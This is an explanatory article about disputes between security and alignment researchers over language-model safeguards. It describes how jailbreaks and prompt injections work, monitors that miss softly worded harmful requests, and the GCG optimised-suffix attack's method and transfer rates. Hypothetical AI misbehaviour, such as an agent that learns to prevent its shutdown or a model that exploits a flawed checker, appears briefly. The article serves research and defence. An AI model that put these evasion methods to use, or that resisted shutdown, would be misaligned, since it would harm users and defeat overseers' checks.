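# How computer security researchers and alignment researchers disagree about language-model safeguards

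## Language-model safeguards and the two fields that study them

A large language model is a computer program that has learned to predict what text comes next from a very large amount of example text. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google turn these models into chatbots, and lately into agents, which read files and web pages and operate other software for a user. A model that can explain chemistry to a student can also explain it to someone who wants to poison people. The companies therefore add safeguards, meaning anything that keeps a deployed model from giving harmful help or taking harmful actions.

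Researchers in computer security and AI alignment both work on language-model safeguards. Computer security researchers study how attackers break systems and how to stop them. Alignment researchers study how to make an AI system pursue the aims its developers intended. The two fields developed mostly separately, but since chatbots reached the general public in late 2022, they have studied the same systems with rather different research habits. Many researchers belong to both fields, and opinions vary a good deal within each.

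### The layers a request passes through

When someone asks a commercial chatbot how to make a nerve agent, the first safeguard is the refusal training the model has already had. In this training, people or other AI systems rate the model's answers to such requests, and the well-rated answers, here refusals, become more likely. The model then has a strong tendency to refuse, but it won't necessarily refuse every time. Such training is not yet robust enough to prevent all misuse, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), so developers also use classifiers, separate AI systems that inspect text and block what they classify as harmful. The paper calls these monitors standard for frontier models.

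An input classifier reads the question first. If it lets the question through, the model answers or refuses, and an output classifier reads the reply. Anthropic runs both checks in real time under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, but only for a narrow class of information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. As a last layer, it runs more powerful classifiers offline after the conversation to look for jailbreaks that the real-time ones missed. It exempts some users from the blocking altogether. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* described similar layers for its flagship model GPT-6 Astra: training to refuse harmful hacking requests, extra protections against misuse, monitoring that can stop activity, and restricted access to the strongest cyber capabilities. Security people call this defence in depth, and *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*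 (2026) reports that the major labs have converged on it.

Every layer has weaknesses. Refusal training can fail when the harm lies in the context rather than in any single request. Input and output classifiers can miss harmful text that is written in code or phrased indirectly. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) adds that they should read the whole conversation, since a user can spread a harmful aim over several innocent-looking turns. Offline monitoring catches a jailbreak only after the model has answered. A company can't fix these problems just by making the model or its filters stricter, because that also turns away legitimate users, such as chemistry students. In its safety overview for Astra, OpenAI claims that the model did better than its predecessor, in the company's own tests, at both blocking harmful requests and allowing legitimate ones.

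In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) tested whether a request that slips past one layer of safeguards gets caught by another. Karne took 647 harmful requests from public benchmarks and put each into three wordings with the same aim, from indirect to blunt. Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, complied at least once in eight tries with 12 of the blunt requests and 340 of the indirect ones. In all, softer wording turned refusal into compliance for 344 requests. For 86% of those, two automated graders agreed that at least one answer was harmful when judged against the original request.

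Four openly available input classifiers did worst on the 344 unlocked requests. Karne set each classifier to flag 1% of ordinary conversations. The best let 153 of the requests through, and the worst let through 321. All seven of the study's main monitors combined, held to the same 1% false-alarm rate, missed 184, more than the best classifier did alone. Karne's explanation is that the model and the classifiers both treat explicit wording as the sign of harm, so they miss the same requests.

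The study also tested probes, a newer kind of monitor that reads the model's internal activity instead of the text. *AI Security Leaderboard* predicts that probes will be harder to bypass in many cases. Karne's probes and a related monitor that also reads the model's internals missed between 259 and 270 of the 344, which was worse than three of the four text classifiers. The study used open models and open monitors, so its percentages may not carry over to the classifiers that Anthropic or OpenAI run. Even so, the results make it risky to multiply the failure rates of separate layers as if the layers failed independently.

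### Jailbreak and prompt injection

People constantly mix up the two best-known attacks on these systems. It helps to ask who is attacking whom.

In a jailbreak the user attacks the developer's rules. Say a company has trained its chatbot not to swear, and a user gets a page of curses out of it by asking for the lines of a sailor's parrot in a play. The user wanted the curses. Only the company has a complaint. (A universal jailbreak is one technique that works across a wide range of forbidden requests, not just for one or a few.)

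In a prompt injection, a third party attacks the user by planting text in something the model will read. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term in September 2022, explains it with a program that combines the developer's instruction to translate text into French with whatever text comes in. Willison (2025) shows in *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup* that a line in the incoming text telling the model to talk like a pirate instead of translating has a good chance of working. In his example, the user types that line. If a stranger put it in a letter that the user wanted translated, the user could get a pirate poem instead of the translation.

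A pirate poem is harmless, but a stranger's message can use the same structure to tell an email assistant to forward password resets. Refusal training helps little here because forwarding an email is fine when the owner asks for it, and the only problem is who is asking.

People use the terms "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection" inconsistently. Willison (2024) argues that they are different attacks, but according to Pillar Security's *The Terminology Problem Causing Security Teams Real Risks*, two standard catalogues of AI attacks, from OWASP and MITRE, classify jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection. A product that promises "prompt injection protection" may therefore protect against either one.

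### Threat models

Whether a safeguard works depends on whom it has to stop. Security researchers describe this in a threat model, which specifies who attacks, what they want, what they know and can do, and what the defender is protecting. Here is an invented example for a public chatbot.

| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| Attacker | One person acting alone, with no laboratory training |
| Goal | Complete, working instructions for a chemical weapon |
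| Knowledge | Jailbreaks posted online and published descriptions of the safeguards |
| Access | An ordinary paid account, which can send text and read replies |
| Budget | A few weeks of evenings and a few hundred dollars |
| Asset | The model's knowledge of weapons, and the people a weapon would hurt |

Whether a safeguard helps can depend on a single assumption about the attacker. If the attacker has a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, classifiers on the company's servers offer no protection, because the attacker can run the model without them. If the attacker is a state with its own chemists, the chatbot may add nothing to what those chemists already know.

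Developers deliberately leave some attackers and attacks out of their threat models. The passages of Anthropic's ASL-3 documents that AI for Less Suffering quotes exclude most nation-state attackers and sophisticated insiders, as well as jailbreaks that are not universal and single pieces of commonly available information. These measures were therefore not meant to stop a jailbreak that extracts one textbook fact.

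### What security researchers brought

The idea behind the "knowledge" row goes back to 1883, when the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher must stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works, so that only the key needs to be secret. His principle has since become a general rule that defenders should assume the attacker knows the design. For a safeguard, that means assuming the attacker has read the paper describing the classifier. It's less obvious what the equivalent of the key is.

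Security researchers also think about the worst case rather than the typical one. Willison calls stopping 99% of attacks a failing grade in application security, because attackers keep trying until they find one that gets through.

Research on image classifiers offers a discouraging precedent for language-model safeguards. In 2013 researchers found that they could make a classifier give any wrong answer they chose by changing an image in ways too small for a person to see. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who has broken many defenses against these altered images, called adversarial examples, described the problem to alignment researchers in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. In his example, a classifier labels a photograph as a tabby cat with 88% confidence. After the photograph is altered, it looks the same to a person, but the classifier labels it as guacamole with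 99% confidence.

Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its error on a fixed set of images, while this attack keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts an image to increase the error. The attacker looks for a change δ, no bigger than some small limit ε, that maximises the loss L(x + δ, y), where x is the image and y its correct label. Anyone who can train a model can attack it this way, so testing a defense ought to be easy.

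Researchers still got it wrong for ten years and, by Carlini's count, in about nine thousand papers. He gave a demonstration using a defense from a top security conference. The model classified 92% of images correctly, and under the paper's own attack its accuracy rose to 100% on the test sample. This was a warning sign, because an attack should lower accuracy. Carlini changed one character to reverse the direction of the attack, and accuracy fell to 5%. The best defenses were less fragile, but their measured robustness had levelled off over the four years before his talk.

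He expected language models to be harder still. Nobody can write down a function that equals 1 exactly when a reply explains how to build a bomb, and text comes in discrete pieces, so an attacker cannot adjust it smoothly like a pixel. He conceded that text offers an attacker far fewer possible inputs than images do, which might make defense easier, but he worried about how to check a defense. He could tell within two days whether an image defense worked, and he thought no one could do that for a language model.

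Carlini also acknowledged a weakness in the precedent. He noted that no one is going to attack an image classifier to make it label cats as guacamole, and that it was perhaps too demanding to assume an attacker who sees the whole model and can change any pixel. Schneier (2023), in *Attacking Machine Learning Systems*, made a related point from within security. Research on these attacks reminded him of cryptanalysis in the 1990s, when complex mathematical attacks made good papers, and he expected that attackers would be more likely to break into most machine learning systems through ordinary insecure software.

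### What alignment researchers brought

Alignment researchers started from a different worry, that a system might do harm without an attacker. Training rewards behaviour that scores well, which is not always what the developer wanted. Standard examples are a cleaning robot that disables its own vision so that it sees no mess, and an agent that learns to prevent its operators from switching it off because it could not finish its task while off. These researchers ask what training has taught the system to pursue, which a filter on user requests doesn't change.

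Refusal training, the main safeguard in commercial chatbots, came out of alignment research. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, point out that it does what its designers intended, which is to reduce harm when users are not trying to get around it. Early red teaming of language models (attempts to elicit bad behaviour in order to train it away) seldom included the attacks a security researcher would have tried.

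Qi and colleagues offer the clearest definitions of the two outlooks. Safety work aims to prevent harm that a system might inflict on the world around it. Security work aims to protect the system itself from malicious outsiders. The difference shows up in the mathematics. Refusal training minimises the average loss over a fixed collection of example requests. Security is a minimax problem, in which the defender minimises the largest loss that an adversary can cause:

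- Safety: choose parameters θ to minimise the average of L(θ, x) over requests x that people are expected to send.
- Security: choose θ to minimise the maximum of L(θ, x) over every request x that an attacker could send.

A failure that happens by accident once in a million conversations barely changes a model's average performance, but an attacker who learns what triggers it can cause it every time.

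Since the first jailbreaks, critics have argued that they matter little because a jailbroken model's bomb instructions are usually naive and impractical. The critics have a point under the safety definition, since little harm follows. Under the security definition, the guardrail is itself worth protecting, so breaking it is a failure even if the instructions are useless. Qi and colleagues think it useful to study whether guardrails can be broken as a separate question, because later models will know more. That seems right, although it also lets researchers report a serious security failure without showing that anyone is in more danger.

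The two aims can also conflict. Training an image classifier to resist attacks tends to lower its accuracy on ordinary images. A safeguard that a determined attacker can bypass may still prevent many accidents. Funders have kept the two aims separate as well. Qi and colleagues cite a US National Science Foundation programme on safe learning systems that explicitly excluded research on securing them against adversaries.

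### The assumption that capability would bring robustness

Some safety researchers saw the problem early. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, described it in March 2023 in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*. The essay says the safety community had "often assumed" that systems would naturally become robust to attack as they became more capable. It offers no survey to support this, and not everyone shared the assumption. Qi and colleagues mention a 2021 research agenda that classed many security problems as safety problems.

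The evidence against the assumption is stronger. FAR.AI's researchers trained an opponent for KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. They used less than 14% of the computing power that went into KataGo, yet the opponent beat a superhuman version of it 97% of the time. The researchers chose Go because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit, since a Go program is built to beat an adversary and searches ahead before it moves. The essay grants that Go might be a special case and that more general systems might be sturdier, but it cites 2022 work in which a language model remained exploitable after a good deal of training against attacks.

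The essay counts robustness as solved if nobody can practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe, a deliberately low bar. It estimates a 20% chance that robustness will be solved before AI transforms society, a 45% chance that it will be solved afterwards and a 35% chance that it never will be. These estimates are one group's judgements from early 2023.

Its motivation also comes from alignment. Many plans for aligning a powerful AI system use a helper system to score or check the main one. If the helper has exploitable flaws, training can push the main system toward exploiting them, because doing so earns a good score. In that setting, the adversary might be the training process itself rather than a person. Carlini makes a similar argument from security, that if a determined attacker can't make a model misbehave, it won't misbehave by chance either.

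Four questions have divided researchers since:

1. Who is the attacker? A specialist with full access to a model can break safeguards that hold against the lone amateur in the table. Researchers disagree about which of them a safeguard should have to stop, and about how much the model adds to what either could do without it.
2. What should a researcher who finds a jailbreak publish? Security has a custom for this, coordinated disclosure: report the flaw privately, then publish after a fix or an agreed period. It works less well when no one knows how to make the fix.
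3. Can jailbreaks be fixed at all, or can developers only make them slower and more expensive to find?
4. Can the model itself be the adversary? If so, developers need defenses against a system that already sits inside the company with legitimate access, and nothing in a filter on users' messages provides them.

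## The 2023 attack papers and the dispute over realistic attackers

By the summer of 2023, people had been jailbreaking ChatGPT by hand for months. One early trick was to pose as a researcher who needed examples of what a chatbot should never say. These tricks spread as anecdotes, which made it hard to tell how often they worked or whether newer models resisted them better. In *Are aligned language models adversarially aligned?*, a talk about two papers he co-wrote that summer, Carlini said the existing jailbreaks lacked both the science and the adversary. Both papers attacked chatbots with methods that had broken image classifiers.

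### Testing chatbots with worst-case inputs

In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023), Carlini, Nasr and colleagues asked whether a chatbot that behaves well with ordinary users still behaves well when given an input designed to make it misbehave. For the most part, they had no particular attacker in mind. They wanted to know how chatbots behave in the worst case, just as an engineer may want to know how a self-driving car handles the worst possible road scene even if nobody would ever stage one.

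Their test of misbehaviour was deliberately crude so that a program could check the results automatically. An attack succeeded if the model printed a chosen toxic phrase of one to three tokens (words or pieces of words). They took two attack programs from earlier research, ARCA and GBDA, and let each choose up to 30 tokens of the user's text. Against GPT-2, an old model with no safety training, ARCA succeeded up to 84% of the time. Against Vicuna, an open chatbot whose makers had trained it on ChatGPT's replies, ARCA succeeded at most 8% of the time and GBDA at most 1%.

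Either Vicuna's training had made it robust or the attack programs were weak. To find out which, the team tested the programs on puzzles known to have a solution. After the word "Barack", GPT-2 almost always continues with "Obama", but an open bracket in front of the name can make it print a closing bracket instead. The team fed GPT-2 huge numbers of contexts and collected rare continuations of this kind, each with a probability of about one in a million. They then ran the attack programs to search for any context that produced the same continuation. ARCA solved 11% of the puzzles and GBDA 3%. With ten times as many tokens, ARCA solved only 31% and GBDA just under 10%. The programs' low scores against Vicuna were therefore weak evidence that Vicuna was safe.

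Images gave a much clearer result. Some open chatbots accept pictures along with text, so an attacker can use the methods that already work on image classifiers. The team succeeded every time against all the image-reading models it tried. When asked for a vile letter to a neighbour, one model wrote a mild, polite complaint, but it produced a stream of abuse when a doctored image was attached. The harm was slight, and the researchers admitted that another reply, on how to get away with murder, was poor advice. They tested no commercial systems because the image versions of GPT-4 and Gemini were not yet public. But they conjectured that a better text attack would work as well on text-only chatbots as the doctored images had on these models.

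### The GCG attack and what it costs

The better text attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), appeared a month later in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023). The team came from Carnegie Mellon University, the Center for AI Safety (a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI), Google DeepMind and Bosch, and included Carlini and Milad Nasr from the earlier paper.

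GCG produces an optimised suffix, a short run of text that a program picks piece by piece to make the model more likely to comply with a forbidden request. The suffix goes after the request, which stays unchanged. Much of the suffix looks like gibberish because the search doesn't reward good English.

The program needs a number to improve, and "the model gives a harmful answer" is not a number. Zou and his co-authors used a stand-in. They measured how likely the model was to begin its reply by agreeing to the request and repeating it. A model that has started to agree usually carries on and answers. The repetition matters because a suffix could otherwise score well by changing the subject, say by asking for a joke. If r is the request, s the suffix and t the agreeable opening, the program looks for the s that minimises

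L(s) = −log p(t | r, s),

where p is the probability that the model assigns to that opening. When p is 1%, the loss L is about 4.6, and when p is 90% it is about 0.1.

Each step of the search changes one token. GCG uses the model's gradient to estimate how changes at each position would affect the loss, and makes a shortlist of promising swaps. It then tries a random sample from the shortlist on the model and keeps the best one. An older program called AutoPrompt worked almost the same way but chose in advance which position to change. GCG considers every position at once, and this small difference made it much more effective.

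In the experiments the suffix was 20 tokens long, and GCG tested 512 candidates at each of 500 steps, for a total of 256,000 queries. That is a tiny fraction of the possible suffixes. Vicuna has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, so there are roughly 10^90 suffixes of that length. Testing every possible replacement of one token would take 20 × 32,000 = 640,000 queries per step, 1,250 times as many as GCG used per step.

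A suffix that works on many requests takes more computation to find, because the program has to score each candidate on all of them. With 25 training requests and two models, the same settings require at most 12.8 million evaluations. The actual number is lower because the program adds the requests one at a time.

GCG needs the model's gradient, so the attacker runs it on a downloaded copy of an open model, where no company sees the queries. Zou and colleagues optimised one suffix on 25 harmful requests and tried it on 100 new ones. It worked on 98% of them against the smaller Vicuna and on 84% against a small Llama 2 chatbot from Meta. AutoPrompt also reached 98% on Vicuna, but only 35% on Llama 2.

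### Transfer to closed models

The team then added suffixes made on open models to 388 harmful requests and tried them on commercial chatbots whose weights they had never seen. The table gives the percentage of requests that succeeded.

| Model | Request alone | Best single short suffix | At least one of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8 | 47.4 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4 | 8.0 | 34.5 | 46.9 |
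| Claude 1 | 0.0 | 37.6 | 47.9 |
| Claude 2 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| PaLM-2 (Google) | 0.0 | 36.1 | 66.0 |

The scoring in the last column favors the attacker, who gets four tries at each request. PaLM-2's answers varied, so the team sampled eight replies from it each time and counted a success if any complied. A reply counted as harmful if it made a reasonable attempt at the task, even if the instructions would not have worked.

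A suffix built for Vicuna most likely worked on GPT-3.5 because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's replies, which made it, in Carlini's phrase, an "unintended ChatGPT surrogate". Researchers had already seen with image classifiers that attacks transfer well between a model and its imitators. This explanation also weakens the most hopeful reading of the table, that newer models were becoming robust. Claude 2 may have held up partly because nobody had used an imitation of it to build the suffixes. Its chat interface also seems to have had a filter that blocked some requests before they reached the model. The researchers still got at least one harmful answer out of Claude 2 by first playing a word game with it by hand.

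The paper is famous for automating jailbreaks, but people did some of the work on GPT-3.5 too. One author spent at most 30 seconds rewording each request on which the suffixes had failed, and nearly all of them then succeeded.

### The decision to publish

Before publishing, the team shared its results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. It left the full attack strings out of the paper and expected the printed examples to stop working soon. But it described the method in full and released the code.

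Zou and colleagues gave three reasons for publishing their attack. The technique was simple and close to methods already in print, so any dedicated team would have found it. Handwritten jailbreaks were already widespread online, so a new one added little harm for now. And they expected the danger to grow as companies let models act on their own, so it was better to expose the weakness early. They did not claim that anyone knew how to fix the weakness.

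On 27 July 2023, Willison (2023) tried one of the team's strings on ChatGPT and it worked as described, so OpenAI had evidently not yet blocked even that example, despite the private notice. The released code is a bigger problem, because anybody can use it to generate new strings after a company blocks the known ones. Advance notice therefore gave companies time only to block examples, and the case for publishing depends mostly on the claim that others would soon have found the method. That claim is plausible, because GCG is a small modification of AutoPrompt.

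In 2025, researchers at a machine learning conference and at Scale AI criticised this kind of work for its assumptions about attackers, not for being published.

### Complaints about unrealistic attackers

*How (not) to hack AI?*, the abstract of a talk at a July 2025 workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that worst-case attacks using advanced optimisation have their place but take up too much of the literature. Attackers needed mathematics to attack image classifiers, but people can write attacks on chatbots themselves. The speaker complained that researchers had mostly ignored a very common kind, in which the user works toward a forbidden answer over several turns. The speaker also distrusted the success rates. Developers have moved away from judgmental refusals, so a newer model may answer a touchy question that an older benchmark still lists as forbidden.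 The benchmark then counts a reply the developer considers normal as a successful attack.

In *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025) made a similar argument at greater length. They work at Scale AI, which supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers. Zifan Wang, the first author, was also second author on the GCG paper, so this is partly a correction from within the field.

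They complain that the harms are vague, noting first that much of what chatbots refuse to say is in public libraries and on Wikipedia. Whether a reply does harm depends on the product. A tool that helps novelists plan crime stories should discuss crimes, but a tool that teaches children arithmetic probably shouldn't. They want red teams to test each product against a written specification of what it may do, so that everyone knows beforehand what counts as a breach.

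They also want researchers to specify whether the attacker is the user or an outsider, and what the attacker wants and why. Researchers should also say how many such attackers there are, how much computing power they have, and whether they can keep querying the model until something works. Much of the research is on single messages that get past a model's safeguards. Wang and his co-authors consider these easier to handle, since filters can catch many of them and developers can patch the rest quickly. Models trained to resist single-message attacks remain highly vulnerable to attacks over longer conversations.

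They make two points about access that conflict with common practice. An attacker can't send unlimited queries to a closed model, because the company may patch the model or ban the account. If the attacker has the weights, a clever prompt is unnecessary, because a little further training (fine-tuning) is generally enough to remove the safeguards.

GCG does better on this test than one might expect. Its scores against Vicuna and Llama 2 measure an attack that few people would use, since anyone with the weights could fine-tune the refusals away. The transfer results are more realistic. The attacker runs the whole search locally, which can take millions of queries for a suffix that works on many requests, and then sends the company at most four messages per request, well within a realistic query limit. The complaint about vague harms applies more strongly, because the GCG benchmark mixes profanity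 and misinformation with bomb-making and cybercrime, and its success rate counts them all equally.

Wang and colleagues also warn that a model's reported failure rate depends on which attacks the red team tries. A red team that tries one successful jailbreak and stops will report a 100% failure rate. If it also tries 99 that fail, it will report 1%, even though the model is equally vulnerable.

They propose judging the whole system, including the staff and software that monitor the model. If a few users send most of the harmful requests, banning those users prevents most of the harm even if every jailbreak works. Developers can also patch new jailbreaks before many people use them. They acknowledge that the proposal doesn't cover cases where one answer is enough to cause a catastrophe. They also concede that testing against a developer's specification may miss dangers to society at large.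 For example, a developer can pass the test by writing a lax specification.

### Undefined harm and unbounded inputs

In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) worried less about realism than about whether anyone could measure progress. The four authors, from ETH Zurich and Google DeepMind, again include Carlini.

The 2023 attack papers compare jailbreaks with adversarial attacks on image classifiers. A typical rule in that research lets the attacker change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range, and the attack succeeds if the classifier gives the wrong label. Researchers didn't expect real attackers to obey this rule, but it let them compare defenses on equal terms, though they still haven't solved the problem.

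Jailbreaks have no such rule, and one is hard to devise. The limit on pixels exists because the right answer depends on the image. If an attacker replaces the cat with a dog, "dog" is the correct label and the classifier hasn't made a mistake. A chatbot should never explain how to build a bomb, whatever the input, so any input is allowed. The attacker may role-play, write gibberish, fill the context window with a very long text or, with access to the weights, retrain the model. Some successes are also trivial. A user who pastes in a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it learns nothing new.

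Success is as hard to define as the attack. Early studies searched replies for certain phrases. Later ones mostly ask another language model to judge whether a reply is harmful, and this causes trouble of its own:

- Many of these judges count any reply that isn't a refusal as a success, even if the content is harmless.
- An attack can fool the judge as well as the chatbot, so that a harmful reply passes as safe.
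- A defense can use the same judge as its own filter. It will then get a perfect score by construction, and its users will be exposed wherever the judge is wrong.

Human judges don't solve the problem either, since a non-expert can't tell whether bomb instructions would work. Companies also update their closed models without announcing it, so a second team may be unable to repeat a measurement on the model the first team tested.

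Rando and colleagues concede that models may be getting harder to jailbreak on average, but they see hardly any improvement in the worst case, because most models still produce harmful text under attack. They also consider the view that the mess is a good sign, since researchers have finally moved from toy problems to real ones. They answer that a field that can't make progress on a small, well-defined problem has little hope with a large, fuzzy one.

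They accept two reasons for writing an attack paper and want authors to say which one applies. A paper may expose a real weakness, in which case an imprecise definition of harm is enough if the danger is clear. Or it may advance scientific understanding, in which case it should study a narrow, formal problem and measure it properly.

The Scale AI group would agree with much of this diagnosis but proposes the opposite remedy. It wants tests to include the accounts, monitors and staff that an attacker would face. Rando's group warns that outsiders can't rigorously test layered and secretive systems. Both are right for their own purposes. A company deciding whether to release a product needs the Scale AI kind of test, while a researcher comparing defenses needs the ETH kind. A paper misleads readers when it runs a formal attack on an open model and then presents the success rate as a measure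 of public danger.

### The case for worst-case attacks

Ordinary testing rarely finds the rare failures that an attacker searches for. In the GPT-2 puzzles, for example, the odd continuation had a probability of one in a million, so a tester who tried 10,000 random contexts would have about a 1% chance of seeing it.

The commercial models in the GCG paper show the same gap on a larger scale. Claude 1 and PaLM-2 complied with none of the 388 plain requests, so both would have had a perfect score in a safety report based on those requests. With the suffixes added, Claude 1 complied with nearly half and PaLM-2 with two thirds.

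Critics who call the attacks unrealistic also conflate the person who finds an attack with the person who uses it. A team of specialists designed GCG, but Willison only had to paste in one of its strings. Even if the attackers who find such strings seem unrealistically well equipped, they can share them with anyone, at least until the company blocks them.

Some alignment researchers believe that a sufficiently advanced model could threaten human survival. Carlini and colleagues point out that if that is true, a single successful attack could be devastating. For such a model, average behavior is the wrong thing to measure. Unlike the argument from rare failures, this argument depends on a belief about future models that many security researchers don't share.

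The optimisers don't find the worst case, and their critics could make more of this weakness. Automated attacks work better than people on image classifiers, but according to Rando and colleagues, skilled people still beat automated attacks on chatbots, often with personas or long conversations that no one knows how to express as a loss function. So although a successful automated attack proves that a weakness exists, a failed one proves very little. The twelve published defenses that researchers broke in 2025 suggest that defenders have been slow to accept this last point.

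### One jailbreak and three attackers

An invented example shows how much the verdict on a safeguard depends on the threat model. Suppose a suffix gets a company's chatbot to comply with half of all forbidden requests. The company reviews conversations afterward, and each forbidden request has a 10% chance of getting the account banned. A paper would report a 50% attack success rate and might leave out the risk of a ban.

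A curious user finds the suffix on a forum and wants to see the chatbot say something shocking. This user needs only one answer, and with these numbers, a single account gets one before being banned about 91% of the time. The jailbreak works very well for this user but hardly matters, because the user doesn't plan to do anything with the answer. Blocking the suffix would probably be enough to stop them.

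A funded criminal group wants 1,000 fraud messages, each written for a particular victim. With the same 50% success rate, it needs about 2,000 requests. An account lasts ten requests on average, so the group goes through about 200 accounts, and its costs now depend mainly on how hard it is to open one. Identity checks and faster bans would hurt this group more than somewhat stronger refusals. If the company blocks the string, the group can rent computers to search for another, or pay someone to reword the requests. The harm also depends on what the group could have done with an open model or a few hired writers.

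The third attacker, the most dangerous of the three, has a copy of the weights and never contacts the company, so no one can ban this person or patch the copy. The suffix would work, but this attacker gains almost nothing from it, and less than the other two do, because a short round of fine-tuning would remove the refusals altogether. The safeguard that matters is protection against copying the weights, which doesn't exist if the company published them itself.

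If the criminal group wanted to build a weapon instead of committing fraud, and one correct answer were enough, it would no longer need 200 accounts. It would have the same 91% chance as the curious user of getting its answer from a single account, and the two accounts might look identical to the company's reviewers.

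## Mathematical arguments that jailbreaks cannot be eliminated

Even a rare failure may be enough for an attacker who needs only one answer, so it matters whether anyone could build a safeguard that never fails. People who think nobody can often cite two papers. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) is about the model itself, and *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) is about the filters around it. Both papers prove theorems, but people who cite them tend to leave out the theorems' assumptions.

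### Bringing out an unlikely behavior

Wolf and colleagues treat a language model as a mixture of two components, one that produces well-behaved text and one that produces badly behaved text. The bad component has a small weight before any prompt, and safety training reduces that weight further. A prompt that resembles the bad component's text increases the weight, so the next sentence is more likely to come from the bad component too.

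A simplified version shows the arithmetic. Let the bad writer start with weight a, and suppose that each sentence of the prompt is r times as likely to come from the bad writer as from the good one. By Bayes' rule, each sentence multiplies the odds on the bad writer by r. After n sentences the bad writer's weight is

a·r^n / (a·r^n + 1 − a).

The table shows this weight for r = 4.

| Sentences in the prompt | Starting weight of one in a million | Starting weight of one in a billion |
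|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.0000001% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 51% | 0.1% |
| 15 | 99.9% | 52% |

If safety training makes the bad writer a thousand times less likely, the attacker needs only five more sentences. In this mathematical model, the attack fails only if the bad writer's starting probability is exactly zero.

The real theorem scores each sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). It guarantees a prompt that brings the model's average score within ε of a fixed negative value, using

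(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences. Here α is the bad writer's starting weight, and e^β corresponds to r.

The theorem has stricter conditions than the illustration. The two writers must stay distinguishable by at least β on average, however long the prompt gets. If they start to agree after a few sentences, further sentences may add little. The bad writer must also stay bad after every possible prompt. The common summary, which Glukhov and colleagues also used, omits both conditions and says that any behavior with a nonzero probability can be brought out.

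Nobody can separate a real model into two writers, so Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Meta's Llama 2 13B chat model to write disagreeable text and used it as the bad writer. They also tried anti-immigration statements. Across these tests they estimated β at 5 to 20 and log(1/α) at 18 to 30. Even the lowest β corresponds to an r of about 150, so r = 4 was a cautious choice. With ε = 0.1, the formula gives prompts of roughly one to seven sentences. The team estimated about three sentences for the disagreeable text, and the original chat model turned disagreeable at about that length. A standard instruction to behave well delayed this by about one sentence.

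These prompts are short, so the result is more than an abstract proof that a bad prompt exists. But it only guarantees a bad next sentence, and getting a model to write something disagreeable is very different from getting correct instructions for a weapon. In a conversation, the attacker also needs more text, because the model's polite refusals become part of the prompt and strengthen the good writer.

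The theorem doesn't cover classifiers, rate limits or account bans, but it suggests what a classifier might look for. If the bad writer starts at one in a million, it has to be about a million times more likely than other writers to produce a given prompt before the odds are even. A monitor that could estimate this ratio would catch such prompts, but no one can compute it directly for a commercial chatbot, and the monitors that Karne tested missed many softly worded requests.

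The theorem also assumes that the model's internal workings stay fixed while it runs. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) dropped this assumption in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* and got the opposite result. Steering means adding a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity as it answers. If the pattern cleanly separates good answers from bad ones, strong enough steering can guarantee a well-behaved answer to any attack, but steering also makes the model worse at ordinary questions. When steering is weak, behavior improves in proportion to its strength, while the loss in correct answers grows only with the square of its strength, so a little steering can improve behavior with little loss of usefulness. With very strong steering, the probability of a correct answer falls toward zero. A developer who can intervene inside the model therefore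 has to decide how much usefulness to give up for better behavior.

### Judging an output by its meaning

Glukhov and colleagues start with the kind of filter that Wolf's theorem doesn't cover. A filter can check an output's form, for example by looking for banned words, or it can try to judge what the output means or does. Checking form is easy but misses most harmful text.

The trouble is clearest when the output is a program. Suppose a model writes a program that searches for a number with some unusual property and deletes the user's files if it finds one. The program is harmful only if the search succeeds, so the filter has to determine whether it will. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will eventually stop. Rice's theorem extends this to every property of what programs compute, except trivial properties that all programs have or none do.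 Sorting programs into harmless and harmful ones is therefore undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can do it correctly in every case.

Real models have length limits and real computers have finite memory, so the result "does not technically apply" to them, as Glukhov and colleagues admit. In principle, someone could check every possible output, but even at the length of a GCG suffix there are far too many. Glukhov and colleagues cite virus detection as evidence that the problem stays hard in practice.

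They then prove a theorem that does cover outputs of limited length. It assumes that the model can put its answers into any reversible code the user describes, and that an encoded forbidden text is still forbidden if the reader can decode it. For any harmless text and any forbidden one, there is a code that turns the forbidden text into the harmless one. Without information about which codes the user knows, a filter can't rule out that a birthday greeting encodes a bomb recipe, so it must block everything or nothing.

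This follows only if the filter has to block anything that might conceivably be harmful. A real user must also tell the model which code to use, and an input filter can read that message. Glukhov and colleagues concede that the strict result doesn't apply to a filter that sees both sides of the conversation. They also note that attackers rarely know in advance which outputs the filter will pass, so they would use a general-purpose code. The output would then usually look like gibberish, and a company could block it, though this would also hinder people with honest reasons for using codes. Still, *Position*, the conference version of the paper (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024), gives an example in which GPT-4-turbo returned unsafe answers in code and other models did not recognise them as harmful.

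### Harmless pieces of a harmful whole

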